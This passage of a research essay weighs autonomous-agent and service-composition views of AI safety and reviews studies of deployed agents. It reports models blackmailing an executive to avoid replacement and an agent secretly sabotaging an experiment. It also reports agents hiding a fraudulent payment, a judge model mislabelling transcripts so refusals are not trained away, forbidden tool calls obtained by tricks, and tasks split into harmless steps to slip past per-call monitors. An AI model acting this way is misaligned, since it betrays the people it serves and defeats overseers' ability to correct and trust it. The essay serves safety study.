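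The products in this report partly support Gwern. Coding tools abandoned Agentless's fixed sequence for the agent loop. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also points out that AI companies build agents because their users want them. But Microsoft moved the other way with its network system, turning repeated agent runs into code.

The economic argument seems to hold when each case is new but to reverse when cases repeat, because a fixed program is then cheaper than either a tool or an agent. Gwern's argument about intelligence holds up better, since even at Microsoft an agent had to find the procedure before code could repeat it.

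### Testing the assumptions

Model-written workflows weaken the assumption that people combine the services. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model combines them in a script that the user doesn't always approve.

People who combine services also act as a safeguard. A developer who connects a customer database to an email service may notice that the combination could leak data, even though each part is safe alone. If a model makes the connection, perhaps nobody will check. This change is consistent with Drexler's forecast, since combining services is itself a human task that thorough automation would include, but it could weaken the safeguard that people provide.

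The assumption of one persistent agent also looks weak, in this case because agents often run only briefly. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts less than a minute. A subagent that reviews one refused refund receives a goal, reports back and stops, so it has little reason to protect a goal that ends with its task.

But a later run can pick up an earlier run's goal from files and messages, even though ending a run clears the model's working history. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro started a fresh session as a research agent at an AI company. It read old Slack messages in which it had supposedly objected to an experiment, and went on to sabotage the experiment. The researchers had set up this history, but real companies keep the same kind of records.

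Short runs may carry a risk of their own. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents handle harmful requests less safely at the start of a session than after a few ordinary tasks. The paper suggests that routine work gradually activates the model's trained behaviour as an agent. Having the agent complete some ordinary tasks first reduced the problem. If the effect holds in workflows, each subagent in a script that starts 300 of them would begin in this less safe state.

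None of this refutes a forecast about more capable systems. Builders told Pan and colleagues that they limit autonomy mainly because agents are unreliable, and someone who holds the agent picture would also expect that at this stage. If METR's time horizon kept growing at its recent pace for another year, it would rise from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Builders would then have much less reason to stop an agent after ten steps, though a bank would still need an audit trail.

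Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is also conditional. It describes what a system would do if it had lasting goals and could plan well enough to protect them, so counting systems without those properties can't test it. The argument doesn't depend on what most systems are like either, because a single agent with enough ability and access could matter even if 99% of deployments were fixed workflows.

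Model-written workflows don't refute the services picture either, because a model that writes a script may be providing one more bounded service. A better test would be to follow the same task, with the same stakes, as models improve. If companies removed its human checkpoints one after another, that would favour the agent picture. VentureBeat asks roughly this question in its monthly surveys, but of different respondents each time.

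### Does safety carry over between designs?

Developers usually test a model's safety in a chat and then deploy it inside something else. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, checked what happens to the results by running six models on the same questions in four ways:

- a direct call to the model
- an agent loop of a type called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
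- a group of agents working together
- a map-reduce pipeline, which splits up a question, sends the pieces to separate model calls and has a final call combine the answers

The 60,112 scored answers cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Compared with the direct call, the pipeline lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. The agent loop and the group of agents each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand for "no real difference".

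The pipeline did worse because it lost information. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the pipeline split them up, most workers never received the answer options. They answered an open question, and the final call then had to turn their replies into a choice. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave every worker the whole question. On multiple-choice items, that version and the direct call both scored 772 out of 1,100. The lower score therefore came from the missing context and had little to do with who chose the order of steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a form of map-reduce as a defense against prompt injection, so developers who adopt it should check what context the steps lose.

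The averages also conceal large differences. On the sycophancy questions, the pipeline lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A developer can't take a model's chat score and subtract a standard amount for the design. (Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which is an awkward choice, but the pipeline's overall effect remains without that model.)

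These questions gave the models no chance to do anything harmful. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models the rules of a simulated bank, which limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a payment to get round the limit. They made the same requests with and without a transfer tool. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With the tool, it broke the rules or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. In one example, the chat version refused to transfer $2,000, while the agent sent $1,000 twice.

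The size of this effect probably won't carry over to current models, since both models tested, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, are old and weak. The abstract also overstates the contrast by describing both models' behaviour in chat as perfect, although Mistral's advice broke the rules in 18% of cases in two of the categories. A chat model without a transfer tool may decline simply because it can't transfer anything.

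Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, avoid that last problem by scoring a model's words and its tool calls in the same run. They asked six newer models for forbidden data such as patient records, usually with a trick meant to get past the model's training. One version of the instructions told the model to check that each request was authorised before calling a tool. Even with that instruction, in 219 of about 4,500 runs the model made the forbidden call but refused in its final reply, so scoring only the replies would count those runs as safe.

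Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but largely by not using tools at all. Among runs with at least one tool call, the six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. The scoring is strict, because any call to a data tool counts as forbidden in most of the simulated workplaces. Still, a fixed workflow that forces a model to call a tool at a certain step could prevent the tool avoidance that made Claude look safe.

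### Agentic misalignment

The best-known experiments supporting the view of models as autonomous agents come from Anthropic. In 2025, it tested 16 models in the role of "Alex", an agent that reads all of a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The emails reveal that an executive plans to replace the model that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. No model blackmailed him in a control version with no planned replacement and no conflict over goals.

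Anthropic deliberately removed the alternatives to blackmail. The emails imply that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that any successor would agree with him. The rates therefore measure what models do when blackmail looks like the only way to succeed, and don't predict how often office agents will blackmail people. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%, which is still too high for the instruction to be a good safeguard.

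The blackmail set-up resembles a deployment with a broad goal, access to everyone's mail and no human checkpoint before sending. Some of the enterprise agents in the AI Agent Index are similar. In the fixed refund workflow, by contrast, the model receives one customer's letter, has no goal beyond the current step, and its reply goes only to that customer. Requiring human approval for outgoing mail would have stopped the blackmail in either design.

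A long run wasn't necessary, however. In most tests, Anthropic put the emails into the prompt as text instead of having the model work through a mail program. The danger came from the model's information and authority, and an agent can have both on its first turn.

According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original failure to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it didn't prepare Claude 4 to act as an agent.

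Their attempts to fix it give some of the best evidence on whether safety transfers. Training on examples of the model behaving well in scenarios very like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the model's answers in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data, using chats without tools in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety training also helped.

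So chat training can carry over to agents, depending on what it teaches. This result comes from one company's models and the scenarios that company chose to measure. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a separate finding that safety training survives later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differs between chats and agents.

### Failures in agents and in single steps

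Models now pass the old test, but in 2026 Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in simulated workplaces and found four kinds. For the last job in the table, they could measure only direct disclosure, not the subtler failure of coaching an employee to leak.

| Simulated job | Failure measured | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent at an AI company | Secretly disabling an experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | Ten models, none in 200 runs |
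| Assistant on a founder's laptop | Altering records to hide a payment | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none |
| Judge of other models' behaviour | Giving a wrong label | Claude Mythos Preview, 85.6% of 90 calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.1% |
| Assistant on a company's Slack | Sending confidential results outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, none |

Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until particular models failed, so these figures don't rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs as a research agent. But at least one similar incident has occurred outside the laboratory, when an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code change.

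The judge result is the most important of the four for mixed systems, because the judge is a single model call rather than an agent. It reads a transcript and returns a label, as many steps in fixed workflows do. In each transcript, a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The prompt added that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the error rate fell to 16.7%, although the transcripts and the correct label hadn't changed.

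The judge had one small task, no tools and no memory of earlier runs, yet a wider preference still determined its answer. Fixed control flow set when the judge ran and the format of its answer, but couldn't ensure that the answer was honest. The transcripts all concerned surveillance or AI welfare, issues on which Claude models tend to take a side, so other models might answer dishonestly on different issues.

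Redesigning the step with a stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced Mythos Preview's error rate, to 6.7%. However, the model then returned no valid label in three quarters of calls, mostly because it refused. A missing label is much better than a wrong one, because a developer can detect it and send the case to a person.

Lynch and colleagues also gave the labelling job to agents that had first carried out a whole audit. When labelling was a single step, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled 62% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled 82%. As agents, Opus mislabelled all ten cases and Sonnet seven out of ten. These results suggest that the failure comes from the model and can appear in both designs, but they don't establish which design is worse, because the transcripts differed and ten runs is a very small sample.

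### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that results from their combination. In the bank experiment, each $1,000 transfer was within the limit, but the two together broke the rule. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which sequences of individually harmless tool calls produced a harmful result in more than 90% of attacks. They acknowledge that their own software has this weakness because it checks one call at a time.

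People can also divide a task across requests, and seeing more of those requests helps a model only if it connects them. In the laptop scenario, the founder of a failing company asks for a series of ordinary office jobs that together hide a payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent a misleading notice to investors, drafted an evasive reply to a question and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes, and by then it had read enough to recognise the fraud. In another run, it refused to send the notice.

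A fixed workflow can make it harder to detect a harmful task that has been split into pieces, because a step that sees only one document can't recognise the whole task. The subagents in a model-written script have the same weakness, but the model that writes the script sees the whole task and could refuse it. If someone spreads the pieces over several accounts or companies, no single model or monitor sees them all, so better alignment of each model can't fully solve the problem.

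### Positions between the two pictures

Some researchers have started to focus on combinations of agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it. In their example, no agent can produce a financial report alone, but a group can when one agent delegates to others that search for news, extract figures and run calculations.

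Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner but drop the idea that people combine the services. In one version of the patchwork, the agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow or physical jobs, so people become the bounded services. They also warn that the change could come suddenly if somebody introduces software that is much better at dividing up work, and that nobody may notice at first. Model-written workflows are an early and limited form of such software.

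Their proposal has four layers of defence:

- markets in which agents trade services under enforced rules, with limited access to the outside world and automatic halts when activity surges
- minimum safety standards for each agent, including alignment and a reliable way to stop it
- monitoring of the whole network, for instance for groups of agents that are becoming unusually capable together
- law, insurance and international standards

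Tomašev and colleagues think such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can observe transactions between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning. Their proposal doesn't rely on people to approve everything, since agents could overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers.

Tomašev and colleagues state that the layers work well together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If two independent checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, only 1% get past both. If the checks always miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. Agents and monitors built on one model may well miss the same things, and the judge experiment suggests they can share motives too. Lynch and colleagues describe the worst case as a research agent that sabotages a training run and a judge that doesn't report it because it shares the agent's objection. They have observed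 each behavior separately, in different models, but not the two together.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on the form AI takes. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change will depend on people and organisations, which adapt more slowly. They treat alignment as one of many defences and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

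This position suits mixed systems well. Railway's 48-hour delay before deletion is a small example of resilience, and it works whether an agent, a script or an employee gives the command. The position is weakest inside AI companies, where the builders are also the users and few outside institutions slow adoption. Anthropic, for example, has rapidly handed research work over to Claude. Kapoor and colleagues are particularly sceptical about open-ended work. They had leading agents write research papers, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

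### What changes for five research programmes

Model alignment is meant to make the model itself behave well, and it has to work in harnesses that weren't included in training. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that training a model inside one harness may not be enough, because the model can still misbehave in another. Kutasov and colleagues' results are more encouraging, but they don't cover every harness.

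Testing the model and its software together avoids that uncertainty. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) does this with 356 tasks that use real tools inside a sandbox. It runs every model in the same harness, OpenHands, so the results may not hold in another. This kind of testing also works less well when a model writes a new workflow for every task, because the system tested is then not quite the same as the one used later.

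Permission limits depend least on the model. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on software that blocked forbidden calls, leaks of personal data fell by between 6 and 31 points, depending on the model. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed a drop of less than about ten points. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it, then requested secret passwords anyway on the reasoning that the access controls would decide. That is harmless only if the controls exist. (Cartagena and Teixeira used their own open-source enforcement software, so they have some interest in its success.)

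When work moves from one harness to another, monitoring has to work in both. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) presents a small monitoring model that judged the safety of agent records correctly 80% of the time in one harness and 84% in another, after extra training on the record format of each. A company that changes its harness may therefore have to retrain its monitor, and with accuracy at those levels it would also need other safeguards.

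Checks on plans, such as APSIS and CaMeLoT, can cover the outline of a model-written workflow but not the choices of the agents inside it.

| Programme | What it assumes | What a mixed system changes | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alignment | Good behaviour in training carries over to use | One model works in many harnesses, and a step may see only part of the task | Every design relies on the model's judgement somewhere |
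| Testing of whole systems | The tested system is the one that runs | The workflow may be new for each task | Tests with tools find failures that chat tests miss |
| Permission limits | Developers know which actions to forbid | Subagents may inherit broad access, and allowed actions can add up to a forbidden result | Blocking an action works whatever the model intended |
| Monitoring | The monitor recognises harm and reports it honestly | Work is spread over many agents, and the monitor may share their model | Complete records let people trace a failure across agents |
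| Checks on plans | The plan exists before the run | The script fixes only the outline | Software can guarantee the order of the fixed steps |

### Which systems to study first

Researchers can't examine everything, and they disagree about where to begin. One side would concentrate on the most autonomous systems, even though these are a small share of deployments. It argues that most fixed workflows can do only limited damage, and that their owners already have reasons to repair them, since customers complain about errors such as wrong refunds. An agent with broad access and little supervision could do irreversible damage. AI companies are the clearest case, because agents there help to build the next models, and a hidden fault could pass into systems that millions of people use. Lynch and colleagues set their sabotage scenario in an AI company largely for this reason.

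The other side would start with ordinary combinations of services, because they are widespread and their failures add up. Suppose shops make ten million automated refund decisions a year and get one in a thousand wrong, at $90 each. Those errors would affect 10,000 customers and total $900,000, without any single incident large enough to make the news. Many companies also build on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them in the same week. Tomašev and colleagues add that dangerous abilities might emerge from a combination even if every part passed its tests. Researchers would miss those abilities if they looked only at the most impressive single agent.

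Much of the dispute is about what kind of harm matters most. If people can recover from the harms, it makes sense to multiply the number of runs by the failure rate and the severity of each failure, and ordinary systems may well cause more total harm. If some harms are permanent, no number of wrong refunds equals one of them, and rare, powerful systems deserve more attention than their share of runs. The argument for focusing on rare, powerful systems is stronger for AI companies, where the stakes are unusually high and outsiders can see little.

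Autonomy is a poor guide to which systems safety researchers should study. The judge that mislabelled transcripts performed only a single step in a data pipeline, but its labels would have shaped the training of future models. Researchers who chose systems by run length or freedom of action would have missed it. It would be better to choose them by what their output can change and whether anyone could undo the change, and then to test the same model both as a single step and as an agent.
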